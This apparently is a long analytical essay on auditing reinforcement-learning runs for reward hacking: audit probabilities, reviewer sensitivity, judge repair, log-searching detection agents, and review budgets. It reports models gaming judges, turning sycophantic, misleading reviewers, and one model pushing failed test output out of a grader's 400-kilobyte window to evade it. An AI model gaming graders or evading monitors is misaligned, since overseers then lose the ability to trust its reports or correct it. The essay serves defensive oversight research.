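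Their setup deliberately creates an arms race, but any audit rule that affects rewards creates a weaker version of one, which is a strong reason to give every accepted rollout some chance of a random audit. In one of Moya and colleagues' simulations, auditing a small, fixed set of responses left exploits common at the end of training, because the correction acted only on exploits in that set. In their language-model runs, every accepted rollout could be audited, so no exploit was permanently exempt from correction.

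Li and colleagues came closest to testing a random minimum in an experiment that used the advantage correction on Countdown-Code. They audited groups with fewer passes more often but kept a minimum audit probability of 10% for the others. In the single run, this left 0.3% exploits, and test accuracy was only 1.2 points lower than when they audited the groups with the fewest passes first. The run used 1,498 audits, not counting the 5,250 labels from the separate panel that they had used to set the audit probabilities.

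A much lower minimum audit rate can't deter exploits by itself. With a 2% chance of an audit and a reward of −2.5 if audited, an exploit still earns 3.38 on average. But the audits can reveal whether exploitation is growing in the groups that the main rule skips. Fifty-nine random audits of accepted rollouts in those groups would probably find an exploit if at least 5% of those rollouts were exploits. If the share is rising, the developer can widen the main rule or pause training.

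### What would change with human reviewers?

The audits in these experiments were automated and cheap, and the researchers assumed they were reliable. Li and colleagues say their strong verifiers were cheap enough that limiting them was a design choice. They haven't tested an expensive or faulty verifier, or training beyond 40 steps. Applying these methods to human review therefore requires some extrapolation.

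The first obstacle is the time audits take. Fewest passes first averaged about 34 audits per step over the LeetCode run. At five minutes each, they would require nearly three hours of reading before every update. An update made without waiting for the verdicts would reinforce the exploits. The developer could apply the corrected rewards later, but by then the policy may no longer write the same answers, and the calculations above assume that the rollouts come from the current policy.

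The developer could instead wait for the verdicts and train only on groups that reviewers have read. Li and colleagues tried an automated version of this on Countdown-Code, and it controlled exploitation as well as "fewest passes first" did. But the policy's responses grew much longer, and 34% of its test responses gave no answer, nearly always because they hit the length limit.

Human errors also weaken the correction. If reviewers audit every exploit but recognise only a fraction *s* of them, an exploit earns 3.5 − 6*s* on average. At *s* = 0.6 this is −0.1, not far below the 0.5 for an honest failure. At *s* = 0.4 it is 1.1, so exploiting earns more than failing honestly even when every exploit is audited. Auditing only some exploits lowers the probability of catching one further, to the audit probability times *s*.

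Those averages don't show the most dangerous case, in which reviewers always recognise one kind of exploit and never recognise another. The first kind then earns −2.5 while the second keeps earning 3.5, so training would replace exploits that reviewers recognise with ones they miss. Li and colleagues give the same warning about automated verifiers with blind spots.

False accusations also do harm, especially under fewest passes first. If a group of 16 contains a single accepted rollout and it is correct, its advantage should be +3.75. If a reviewer mistakes it for an exploit, the advantage becomes −3.75, and the update discourages the only correct answer to a hard problem. I would want a second reviewer to confirm a verdict before it triggers a negative reward, at least in groups with very few passes.

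### Repairing the judge between rounds

Human labels are probably more useful for repairing the judge than for correcting individual rewards. A corrected reward affects only one group in one update, whereas a repaired judge can detect similar exploits in rollouts that no human has read. The labels also don't have to arrive within a training step, since the developer can pause the run, retrain the judge and continue.

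Beigi and colleagues tested an automated version as a baseline by retraining the judge on the Hacker's exploits, then training a new policy against it. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy means abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees, and code gaming means tricking the tests, as classified by GPT-4.

| Training | Sycophancy | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 3.8% |
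| Original judge | 67.6% | 56.9% |
| Retrained judge | 43.1% | 32.3% |
| Original judge, with the Auditor reducing rewards | 36.4% | 18.4% |

Retraining the judge prevented about 73% of the rise in sycophancy and 46% of the rise in code gaming, but the new policy still found plenty to exploit. The comparison is also weak evidence of how many human labels a repair would need, because the training examples came from a model built to find exploits, not from reviewers reading a small sample.

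A developer using human labels to repair the judge should first return the policy to a checkpoint from before exploitation began. Otherwise the policy will start training against the new judge with its exploits intact, and any that the repair missed will already be common. The judge's retraining data should pair confirmed exploits with correct answers to the same prompts, including correct answers that share harmless features with the exploits. If every example with a confident tone is an exploit, the judge may learn to penalise confidence instead of checking the claim. The data should also keep exploits from earlier rounds, for the same reason that Beigi and colleagues kept a store of old ones.

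The repaired judge then needs its own audit before training resumes, because fine-tuning can make a judge easier to exploit, as Huang and colleagues found. The policy may also start exploiting a different flaw. The developer should keep some randomly chosen audits out of the retraining data to measure the new judge's errors on rollouts it wasn't trained on.

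## How reliable are the reviewers, and can software sort their queue?

Reviewers' mistakes carry over into any judge retrained on their labels and into every estimate that uses audits. Reviewers can approve an exploit, which lowers their sensitivity, or reject a legitimate rollout, which lowers their specificity. *Specificity* is the probability that a reviewer who reads a legitimate rollout approves it. At a specificity of 95%, reviewers reject one in 20 of the legitimate rollouts they read.

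### How reviewer errors distort the exploit share

Suppose reviewers with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% read 1,000 random rollouts.

| True exploit share | Exploits caught | False accusations | Share of rollouts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | about 50 | 5.8% |
| 20% | 160 | 40 | 20% |
| 40% | 320 | 30 | 35% |

When exploits are rare, the reviewers reject too many rollouts. At a true share of 1%, they reject nearly six times as many as they should, and about 86% of the rejected rollouts are legitimate. At 20%, false accusations and missed exploits happen to be equal in number, so the reviewers reject the right total. Above 20%, missed exploits outnumber false accusations, and the reviewers reject too few.

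The observed share is the sum of the caught exploits and the false accusations:

observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives the correction:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the first row, the formula gives (0.0575 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0075 / 0.75, or 1%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula and traces it to Rogan and Gladen (1978). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to model judges, as Choi and colleagues did in their test against direct checking.

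The correction is unreliable when exploits are rare. If the true specificity is 94% but the developer assumes 95%, the corrected share in the first row is 2.3% instead of 1%. If it is 96%, the corrected share is slightly negative. Even with both rates known exactly, 1,000 audits leave a margin of error of about 1.9 percentage points, so the developer couldn't tell a 1% share from zero. Less reliable reviewers widen this margin by shrinking the formula's denominator. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the variance grows with the inverse square of the denominator, so halving the denominator quadruples the variance.

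An alarm depends less on exact rates, because a steady stream of false accusations becomes part of the normal rejection rate on a CUSUM chart. But a new, stricter group of reviewers could set off the alarm even if the policy hasn't changed.

### Can people spot errors that training has polished?

Training a model can make reviewers less sensitive to its errors. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that training on human feedback made wrong answers more convincing to people with limited time, without making the models better at the task. That training rewarded human approval directly. Training with a model judge rewards the judge's approval instead, so the answers it favours will fool people only where they share the judge's weaknesses, such as trust in a confident tone.

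*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared models before and after the same kind of training. Afterwards, evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of responses, an increase of 48%. On the Marketplace benchmark, four kinds of misleading language also became more common: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims, and paltering, which means misleading people with statements that are literally true. The ratings measured satisfaction, so they don't show how many of these statements a reviewer would catch when looking for them.

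A developer can't simply reuse a sensitivity measured in such studies, because sensitivity depends on the task, the kind of exploit and the time reviewers spend on each answer. It can also change within a run. Suppose the exploit share doubles from 10% to 20% while the exploits become so convincing that sensitivity falls from 80% to 40%. With specificity still at 95%, reviewers reject 12.5% of rollouts at first and 12% later. If the developer applies the original sensitivity both times, its corrected estimate of the exploit share falls from 10% to 9.3%.

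*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* warns of this error when an evaluator uses one set of error rates to compare two models that the judge doesn't grade equally well. The warning also applies to comparing two checkpoints of a policy, so developers need to keep measuring reviewers' error rates during the run.

### Hiding the judge's verdict

Reviewers may also anchor on the judge's verdict, staying too close to it when forming their own. Suppose they accept 30% of the judge's approvals without checking them. Their sensitivity falls from 80% to 56%, while their specificity rises slightly to 96.5%. If 10% of the approved rollouts are exploits, reviewers now reject 8.8% of all approved rollouts instead of 12.5%, so the judge looks better even though neither it nor the policy has changed.

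Some evidence suggests that model reviewers anchor on earlier reviews. Anthropic asked Claude Mythos Preview to review part of the system card, the report that accompanied the release of Claude Opus 4.8. The reviewer found an earlier review of the Opus 4.7 card in internal discussions it could access, and it produced a very similar one. Anthropic had to tell it to avoid earlier reviews.

In a separate test, Anthropic gave model graders transcripts, which are records of a model's work on a task, and told them that either Claude or another company's model had written each one. The same weaker model had actually written them all. The label alone led Opus 4.7 to score the "Claude" transcripts slightly higher, by up to 0.4 points on a ten-point scale. Opus 4.8 showed no measurable difference.

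Human reviewers should therefore give a verdict before they see the judge's score, any software warning or another reviewer's opinion. They can look at this information afterwards and revise their verdict, as long as the developer records both. But hiding the score doesn't help much if the queue contains only accepted rollouts, because reviewers will know that the judge approved everything in it. Mixing in some rejected rollouts fixes this and also helps the developer estimate how many correct answers the judge rejects.

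The blinded audit by Wang and colleagues is a useful template. Five of the authors practised on separate examples, then rated the visibility of a planted shortcut in 120 outputs as absent, emerging or dominant. They did not see the reward, the training step, the detection software's prediction or each other's labels. On average, two annotators gave the same label 85% of the time. Only one output received both "absent" and "dominant" labels.

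However, on 17 of the 120 outputs, at least one annotator said the shortcut was absent while another said it was present. An early alarm depends on telling these two cases apart, and these annotators already knew which shortcut to look for. Reviewers who have to discover an unfamiliar exploit will probably agree less often. Agreement also doesn't prove that reviewers are right, because five people can all miss the same exploit.

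### Testing reviewers with planted items

To measure sensitivity, a developer can plant known exploits in the queue without telling the reviewers which items are planted. If reviewers catch 40 of 50, their sensitivity is about 80%, with a 95% interval from 67% to 89%. They may still be much worse at catching one kind of exploit than another. For example, they might have caught all 25 false claims of authority but only 15 of 25 empty promises of a proof.

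Good exploits to plant in the review queue as tests include those confirmed in earlier runs, tricks found while testing the judge before training, and recent exploits that reviewers took a long time to recognise. Old or obvious examples overstate how well reviewers catch exploits in current rollouts. Planting too many has a similar effect, because reviewers who see exploits often may look harder than usual. The developer also has to exclude planted items from any estimate of the exploit share.

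Measuring specificity requires a far larger set of rollouts, all known to be legitimate. Estimating a specificity of 95% to within one percentage point would take about 1,800. When exploits are rare, having a second reviewer check every rejection is usually less work.

With the 1% exploit share from the first table, reviewers reject about 58 of 1,000 rollouts. If a second reviewer with the same error rates reads those 58 blind and makes independent mistakes, that reviewer also rejects about six exploits and two or three legitimate rollouts. The two reviews together have a sensitivity of 64% and a specificity of 99.75%. The second review reduces the margin of error on the corrected share from 1.9 to 0.9 percentage points and adds only about 6% more reading.

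The developer can't find exploits that the first reviewer approved by checking only rejections, so it also needs blind second reviews of a random subsample that includes approvals. Suppose the second reviewer finds 30 exploits in that subsample, and the first had caught 24 of them. The first reviewer's sensitivity is then about 80%, provided the second flagged nothing wrongly and the two miss exploits independently. If they tend to miss the same exploits, the true sensitivity is lower. Double review can't reveal an exploit that fools everyone in the group, but the developer can include exploits that fool most people among the planted items.

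### An agent that searches the training log

Even accurate reviewers can read only a small part of a run, so it helps if software can decide what they read first. Wang and colleagues built a detection agent that works from a log of prompts, outputs, rubrics and visible scores. It searches for a shortcut and the steps where that shortcut spreads, then either issues an alert with evidence or stops without issuing an alert.

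The researchers compared it with Claude Code, a general coding agent that could also search the log and write analysis scripts. They also tested two step-wise monitors, which read three outputs at each of 16 evenly spaced steps and judged each step separately. Only one of these monitors saw the scores. The reference onsets came from automated measurements, not human reviewers.

| Detector | Average error in steps | Earliest prediction, relative to onset | Runs missed |
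|---|---|---|---|
| Detection agent, Qwen3.5-plus | 20 | 6 steps before | 0 of 6 |
| Detection agent, Qwen3.5-397B | 28 | 15 before | 0 of 6 |
| Claude Code, Qwen3.5-plus | 33 | 5 after | 0 of 6 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet | 45 | 15 before | 0 of 6 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus | 46 | 180 before | 0 of 6 |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku | 70 | 302 before | 0 of 6 |
| Step-wise monitor | 72 in the runs it caught | 146 before | 3 of 6 |
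| Step-wise monitor with scores | 100 in the runs it caught | 188 before | 3 of 6 |

The search method seems to matter, since the specialised agent made smaller errors than Claude Code when both used Qwen3.5-plus. Looking at single steps was much less reliable. In one run that both monitors missed, the policy learned to end its answers with phrases such as "feel free to ask". Such a phrase looks harmless in a single answer and becomes suspicious only when it spreads through the run.

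The agent's results were also more stable. When the researchers repeated the test on four of the runs, the agent's predicted onset typically varied by about eight steps, compared with about 164 for the monitor without scores. The agent cost about five cents per run at the prices the researchers paid. When allowed very few searches, it often raised its alert only near the end of the run.

The software can date a problem accurately and still misidentify its cause. In a run with a planted reward for self-praise, the version that used Qwen3.5-397B was only one step off but attributed the problem to a formatting template. A developer who trusted that explanation might have repaired the wrong flaw in the judge, so someone has to read the evidence before acting on it.

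The test gives no false-alarm rate, because all six runs contained exploitation. Wang and colleagues had two other runs in which the policy never exploited its planted bonus, and these would have been a natural check. The early predictions in the table suggest that false alarms could be a problem, since an alert 302 steps before onset would have been wrong when it was raised.

Two authors checked the model judge that served as the measure of true quality. They split the work of scoring responses from 24 randomly chosen evaluation steps, using the same rubrics as the judge. Their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. This suggests that the judge was a reasonable reference, but an average absolute difference doesn't show whether its errors mostly favoured the policy. Any flaws in the rubrics would also affect both sets of scores.

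### How laboratories review training runs

Large training runs depend on automated reading because they produce too much text for people to read. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes two models trained mainly on coding tasks, with rewards from both tests and model graders. Each training step produced about 25,000 trajectories (rollouts that include the model's actions), which averaged 110,000 to 150,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. Even at five minutes per trajectory, a person would need more than 2,000 hours to review a single step.

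Before training, Xiaomi had an agent search the coding environments for exploits, fixed what it found, and repeated this until the agent found no more. For many tasks, another agent read four attempts at a solution and compared its verdicts with the rewards. Disagreements flagged tasks for further review. Regular audits of the trajectories continued throughout training.

During training, a model grader also compared the attempts at many coding tasks. When it confirmed that a solution relied on a leaked or outside answer, it set the reward to zero. Xiaomi reports that confirmed exploits stayed below 2% of trajectories throughout training for both models.

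That is still up to about 500 trajectories per step, and it includes only the ones the checks caught. If the checks caught half of the exploits and had no false positives, the true share could have been as high as 4%. Xiaomi's account of the audits gives no figure for how many trajectories people read.

Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from the training of Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Opus 4.7 summarised them in stages and rated each summary for surprising or concerning behaviour. "Several researchers" then read summaries and related transcripts at many points during training, though the system card doesn't say how many.

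The review found Opus 4.8 speculating about how to please a grader instead of doing the task as intended in about one training episode in 1,000. For example, it sometimes chose an answer by guessing what a hidden test would catch. Not every episode was a successful exploit, but developers would want to know about the pattern. Without software to sort the transcripts, reviewers would have to read about 3,000 at random for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

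Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that monitoring of internal use caught attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. At that rate, reviewers would need to audit at least 30,000 random completions for a 95% chance of finding one such case. The card also includes a review of training data, which seems to have become a regular part of Anthropic's releases.

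### Why people should also read what the software clears

These examples are a good reason to let software sort the queue, but reviewers who read only flagged rollouts will miss whatever the software misses. A summary may leave out the one detail that shows an exploit. The rollout's text may not contain the evidence either, since Anthropic's analysis of Opus 4.8's internal activity suggested that the model sometimes thought about graders without writing it down.

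A model can also exploit the limits of what the software reads. During internal use of Opus 4.8, a model grader that read only the last 400 kilobytes of each transcript kept sending the model back to work because of failed tests. The model decided to stop writing "failed" and to produce enough clean output to push the earlier failures out of the part the grader read. Anthropic's separate monitoring caught this, so a second check with different limits is useful.

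The second check also needs to make different mistakes from the first. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique, points out that most of Anthropic's evaluators come from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Kohli's panel showed that judges from different families can share errors, so switching to another company's model may not be enough.

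The policy being trained is a particularly poor choice for screening its own outputs for human review. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) found that models trained to persuade produced more obvious fabrications as training went on, but became worse at recognising them. Putting a model back in the persuasive role could make its recognition even worse, but asking about its claims outside that role didn't fully solve the problem.

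Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that policies can exploit monitors used as rewards. A drop in flags may therefore mean that the policy has learned to evade the monitor, and only an independent check of unflagged rollouts can show whether it has.

Suppose software flags 400 of 20,000 rollouts and clears the other 19,600. If 5% of the cleared rollouts contain exploits and the two-reviewer check has a combined sensitivity of 64%, auditing 93 cleared rollouts at random gives a 95% chance of finding and confirming at least one exploit. Reviewers should read the audited rollouts in the same blind queue as the flagged ones, so that they don't become less careful with rollouts they know the software has cleared.

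These audits also help estimate what share of exploits the software catches. If reviewers confirm 120 exploits among the 400 flagged rollouts and two in a random 300 of the cleared ones, the cleared group probably contains about 130 more that reviewers would confirm. The software would then have caught just under half. Because this estimate relies on only two finds, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 88%. Auditing more cleared rollouts would narrow the range but leave less time for the flagged ones.

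## How should the cost of review be weighed against undetected reward hacking?

Human review of rollouts costs money, and so does training that reinforces undetected exploits. More review increases spending on reviewers but reduces the cost of those exploits. A developer who can roughly estimate both costs can work out how much review minimizes the total.

### What a review costs

Simple human labels cost less than a dollar each. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) paid crowdworkers £9 an hour to label TikTok comments for hate speech. Each label took about 25 seconds and cost about 8 cents. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people judged whether "they" referred to one person or several, which took one to two hours per 100 examples. Crowdworkers cost $41 per 100 examples, but the researchers also paid workers whose answers they discarded, so 100 usable answers cost $93.

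Judging longer answers takes more time and more expensive reviewers. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), 51 lawyers gave 3,069 verdicts on legal work written by language models, and the verdicts with usable timings took 4.8 minutes on average. The paper values some of the lawyers' time at $125 an hour and the rest at $1,000, or about $10 and $80 per verdict. Prices also vary by country and task. *LexPilot* (2026) hired two law graduates in China at $15 an hour, and each checked 800 legal consultations in 15 hours, or 28 cents per check. The writing experts in *RAVEL* (2026) received $10 for scoring nine texts. *Metric Match* (2026) puts an oncologist's time at up to $500 an hour.

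*AI Trainer Salary*, a pay survey by Mercor, which recruits experts for AI laboratories, gives an average of $31 an hour in early 2026, with $12 to $25 for beginners and $75 to over $200 for specialists. Mercor's own contractors earn more. Fortune (2026) reported an average of $86 an hour in January, and a later Swedish article, Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, gives $111, with $110 to $250 for doctors and $60 to $150 for lawyers. Mercor's chief executive says demand is three to four times what the company can supply, so a developer may not find an expert quickly even at these rates.

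The examples below use $5 per review, which is five minutes at $60 an hour. Model judges are usually much cheaper, but not always. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) estimates that an expensive commercial model would cost about $0.36 per example and a self-hosted one at most $0.0025. Three crowdworkers together cost £0.41 per example.

### Which other costs have a price?

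If the developer pauses training to wait for verdicts, the idle computers still cost money. If training continues, slow reviews allow more exploitation before the verdicts arrive.

False alarms cost money too. Suppose each one wastes $1,000 in paused training and repeat reviews, and the developer's CUSUM chart averages at least 500 audits between false alarms. False alarms then add at most about $2 to the cost of each audit, on top of the reviewer's pay.

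Wasted compute is easy to estimate. If the developer returns to a checkpoint from 40 steps ago, it loses roughly the compute used for those steps. The harm from a damaged model is harder to estimate. It includes at least the work of repairing the model, but nobody can be sure that a repair removed everything the policy learned from reward hacking.

Harm after release is the hardest cost to estimate. A developer might guess how many customers would leave over a coding assistant that cheats on its tests, but nobody can reliably price the harm from a medical assistant that has learned to sound thorough while missing a dangerous symptom. Any figure for damage should separate billed costs from guesses.

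### A rule for one training loop

Suppose people review *m* random rollouts per step at a cost of *c* each. Exploitation begins with probability *h* at each step and then does damage *d* on every step until someone notices. If exploits make up a share *q* of rollouts and reviewers recognise a fraction *s* of them, the average detection delay is 1/(*mqs*) steps. The expected cost per step is therefore

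cost = cm + hd / (mqs)

The first term grows with *m* and the second shrinks. One more review per step costs *c* and saves about hd/(m²qs). The total is lowest where these are equal:

m = √(hd / (cqs))

Suppose *c* = $5, *d* = $2,000, *h* = 1/300, *q* = 5% and *s* = 0.6. These values are illustrative, not measured. The best number of reviews is then √44.4, or about 6.7 per step. Reviews and expected damage each come to $33 per step, because the two are always equal when their sum is smallest. Over 300 steps, the developer spends $10,000 on 2,000 reviews, and exploitation lasts five steps on average before someone finds it.

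| Change to the example | Best number of reviews per step | Total cost per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7 | $67 |
| Damage of $8,000 per step | 13.3 | $133 |
| Onset probability of 1/3,000 | 2.1 | $21 |
| Reviews cost $20 | 3.3 | $133 |
| Exploit share of 1% | 14.9 | $149 |
| Reviewers recognise 30% | 9.4 | $94 |

If a step of a small experiment is worth only $1, the formula gives one review every seven steps.

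The estimates don't need to be precise. Doing twice or half the best number of reviews raises the total cost by only 25%, so a developer who misestimates the damage by a factor of four adds no more than that. An error by a factor of 100 raises the total cost about fivefold.

The formula also helps in choosing reviewers. At the best *m*, the total cost depends on *c* and *s* only through their ratio, so the best reviewer has the lowest cost per recognised exploit. A $10 reviewer who recognises 60% of exploits is therefore a better choice than a $2 reviewer who recognises 10%, because each recognised exploit costs about $17 instead of $20.

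Slow verdicts can cost more than everything else in the example. A turnaround of *T* steps adds *hdT* to the cost per step, however many rollouts people review. At 50 steps, that is $333, five times the $67 total for everything else. Halving the turnaround would save $167 per step, while doubling reviewers' pay would add only $28.

### Where a constant exploit share misleads

The formula assumes that exploitation starts at a fixed share and stays there, but real exploits spread. If the share grows from zero by a constant amount each step, the average delay is inversely proportional to the square root of *m*, so doubling the reviews shortens it by 29% rather than by half. If the share grows by one percentage point per step and the other inputs are unchanged, the best number of reviews is about 4.9 instead of 6.7. If it grows by a tenth of a point per step, the best number is about 10.5.

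Damage may depend on the exploit share as well. A step with 1% exploits probably teaches the policy less bad behaviour than one with 50%. If the damage is *D* times the share, the share cancels out of the expected cost:

cost = cm + hD / (ms)

This holds whether the share is constant or growing, provided the run lasts long enough for someone to find an exploit. Setting *D* at $40,000 gives the original $2,000 at a 5% share, and the best number of reviews is again 6.7. At a 1% share it is still 6.7, whereas the first formula gave 14.9. The first formula is better when the loss is compute that the developer will discard whatever the share, and the second is better when each reinforced exploit does harm.

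Using an average for an uncertain share is also a mistake. If the share is equally likely to be 1% or 9%, 6.7 reviews per step would take 25 steps to find the hacking at 1% and about three at 9%. The average delay is 14 steps instead of the five calculated from the average share of 5%, and the best number of reviews per step rises to 11.

Neither formula works for exploits that reviewers can't recognise. As *s* approaches zero, the recommended number of reviews grows without limit, although no amount of reading by those reviewers would help.

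### Sharing reviewers among several loops

If one team reviews several loops, an extra review should prevent the same expected damage wherever the team does it. Otherwise, moving a review from one loop to another would reduce the total. For reviews of equal cost, this makes the number in each loop proportional to

√(hd / (qs))

A loop with four times the damage gets twice the reviews. If the loops run at different speeds, the developer should count reviews, onsets and damage per hour instead of per step.

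Suppose a team can review 13 rollouts per step across three loops that run at the same speed. Reviewers recognise 60% of exploits in each loop, and the other inputs are again invented.

| Loop | Onset probability | Damage per step | Exploit share | Reviews by the rule | Reviews with a minimum of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding help | 1/300 | $2,000 | 5% | 4 | 3.7 |
| Medical advice | 1/300 | $8,000 | 5% | 8 | 7.3 |
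| Short stories | 1/1,200 | $2,000 | 20% | 1 | 2 |

The rule's allocation leaves expected damage of $181 per step, compared with $260 if the team divided its time equally. The team is also too small, since a 14th review would cost $5 and prevent about $13 of damage. With no limit on the team, the single-loop formula would give about 22 reviews in total.

If medical reviews cost $20 each, the others cost $5, and the team has a fixed sum to spend, the number of reviews in each loop should be proportional to √(hd/(cqs)). Medical advice and coding help then get the same number of reviews, because the fourfold price of medical reviews offsets the fourfold damage.

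One review per step gives the stories little protection, since their low onset probability is a guess. The minimum of two comes from the detection formula for random checks. If 5% of stories contain an exploit and reviewers recognise 60% of exploits, 99 audits give a 95% chance of catching at least one, and two reviews per step reach that number in 50 steps. The minimum raises the expected damage in the table from $181 to $189, a small cost for protection in case the guess is wrong.

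Exposure, the expected number of rewards that a known flaw earns per step at the start of training, can help set *h*. Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation begin in 12 of 36 main runs of 300 steps, or about once every 900 steps. They had planted the exploits, so this is only a rough starting point. In their fitted curve, exploitation began about four times sooner when exposure was four times higher. If two loops had top exposures of 4 and 1 but were otherwise alike, a developer could assume a fourfold difference in *h* and give the first loop twice the reviews. The exploit share in the formula should stay the same for both, because basing it on exposure would cancel the difference in *h*.

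Low exposure is weaker evidence than high exposure, because exposure covers only the flaws someone thought to measure. A developer can raise *h* above a common starting value when exposure is high, but should be cautious about lowering it when exposure is low.

### Choosing the best of several candidates

Audits can also help a developer choose between checkpoints, judges or training recipes. Statisticians call this *best-arm identification*. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied a version in which a model judge cheaply scores every output and a person can audit some of them.

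No procedure can reliably pick the best candidate from the judge's scores alone if the judge may favour some candidates over others. The proof uses the same idea as Moya and colleagues' proof about training records, that two situations with different right answers can give a procedure identical inputs.

In each round, their algorithm for auditing individual outputs samples the current leader and the challenger that could still plausibly beat it, and occasionally checks the other candidates. For each candidate, it can more often audit the kinds of cases where the judge's errors vary most, but every case keeps a minimum chance of being audited. It stops when the leader's lower confidence limit is above every other candidate's upper limit.

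This guarantee can require many rounds. In one experiment with four candidates, the confidence intervals were valid in all 1,000 simulated runs, but no run reached a decision within 2,000 rounds.

Ao and colleagues had more success with a different procedure on BANKING77, a set of bank customers' questions. They compared four combinations of model and prompt on 385 questions to find one within one percentage point of the best, using published labels in place of live reviewers.

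| How they chose questions to label | Average labels needed | Total cost, in units of one label |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 222 | 237 |
| Only where the four answers differed | 28 | 43 |
| Adaptively, among those questions | 24 | 39 |

The four combinations gave the same answer to 338 of the 385 questions, so labeling those questions could not change how the combinations ranked. Most of the saving came from skipping those questions.

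Skipping human review of unanimous cases is safe for choosing between candidates, but it can miss exploits. If four checkpoints have all learned the same exploit, their outputs may agree and their ranking may be correct. The developer would then pick the best of four flawed models without reading the outputs that show the exploit, so the chosen model still needs random audits.

### Splitting money between the judge and people

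To measure a single checkpoint, a developer can generate many outputs and have people label only some of them. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derived the share of outputs that people should label to get the most precise unbiased average for a given budget:

human share = √((c_judge / c_human) × E / (V − E))

Here *E* is the average squared difference between the judge's scores and the human ones, and *V* is the variance of the human scores. The formula applies only when *E* is less than V × c_human/(c_human + c_judge). Otherwise, the judge is too inaccurate to be worth its price, and people should label everything.

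Exploitation can move a judge past that limit. If a policy answers 20% of questions correctly, and the judge rejects 5% of correct answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones, *V* is 0.16 and *E* is 0.09. If the judge costs $0.05 per output and a human label costs $10, people should label about 8% of the outputs. If the policy then learns to get 90% of its wrong answers accepted, *E* rises to 0.73, and the whole budget should go to human labels instead of following the split calculated before training.

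glide's *Cost estimates available*, a tutorial for a Python library, works through the method with the same prices and simulated data. A budget of $6,000 would pay for 600 human labels alone. The method instead bought 575 human labels and 4,819 judge labels, and the estimate was about as precise as one from 1,374 human labels. A quarter of the budget went on labelling 150 outputs with both sources to find out how good the judge was.

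Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues also derived a version that sends more of the hard cases to people, which helps when the judge is much less accurate on some outputs than on others. Such targeting can keep an estimate valid even when several judges fail together. Gao, Hu and colleagues tested simulated judges that all failed on the same 8% or so of items. Their adaptive audits still gave valid intervals because they selected items at random with known probabilities, so validity didn't depend on the judges' accuracy.

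In a training loop, the developer has already paid for the judge to score every rollout. How to split the budget between judge scoring and human review therefore matters mainly when the developer generates extra outputs to evaluate a checkpoint. The split is chosen to minimise the error of an average, so it does not determine how many audits are needed for an alarm.

### Rare and severe harm

The cost rule assigns the same number of reviews to a common, cheap problem and a rare, expensive one if *h* times *d* is the same. An onset probability of 1/300 with damage of $2,000 per step gives 6.7 reviews per step, and so does an onset probability of 1/300,000 with damage of $2 million per step. But after an average delay of five steps, the first problem costs $10,000 and the second $10 million. A large company might absorb many losses of the first kind, but a single loss of the second kind could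 ruin a smaller firm or injure people who never agreed to the risk.

With a fixed detection standard, the developer doesn't have to estimate either number. The developer might require a 95% chance of finding a 1% exploit share within 50 steps, whatever the review costs. If reviewers recognise 60% of the exploits they audit, that takes 498 audits, or about ten per step.

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, apply a similar idea to judges of factual answers. The user sets a maximum error rate, and the method uses labelled examples to set how confident the judge must be to give a verdict. If the judge is not confident enough, it searches the web and tries again. If it is still not confident enough, it abstains and flags the case for human review, though the researchers did not carry out that review. The labels in their experiments came from automated comparisons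 with reference answers.

The guarantee requires the labelled examples to come from the same distribution as the cases the judge will see, but training can change those cases. It also counts every error equally, so a judge could meet a 5% error limit while making most of its errors on the most dangerous questions.

Supporters of expected-cost minimisation can reply that a fixed standard implicitly puts a dollar value on the damage from undetected reward hacking. At $5 per review and with the other inputs from the original example, ten reviews per step would be the best number if the damage were $4,500 per step. At $80 per review, the same standard implies damage of $72,000 per step. A developer who would never accept the second figure is applying the standard without asking whether reviewers could prevent more harm elsewhere.

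The best argument for a fixed standard is that nobody can estimate *h* for an event that has never happened. By the rule of three, 100 runs without a severe exploit are consistent with a rate as high as about 3%. The true rate could be a thousand times lower, in which case the cost rule would give about a thirtieth as many reviews. Adding a guessed price for human injury makes the result even less reliable.

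The disagreement hardly matters when reviewers are cheap. In the original example, ten reviews per step cost $72 in total, including expected damage, compared with a minimum of $67. If each review costs $80, ten reviews per step bring the total to $822, compared with a minimum of $267.

A reasonable compromise is to use a fixed standard to set the minimum amount of review wherever exploitation could cause severe or irreversible harm, and to use the cost rule for any review beyond that minimum. This still requires deciding what counts as severe, but not putting a value on the harm. The standard also has to specify which kinds of exploit it covers.

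### Another hour of reading, or a better check?

A reviewer can complete 12 reviews in an hour at five minutes each. At the best number of reviews, those 12 prevent about $60 of expected damage, which equals their cost. Another use of the hour is better only if its expected benefit is greater than that.

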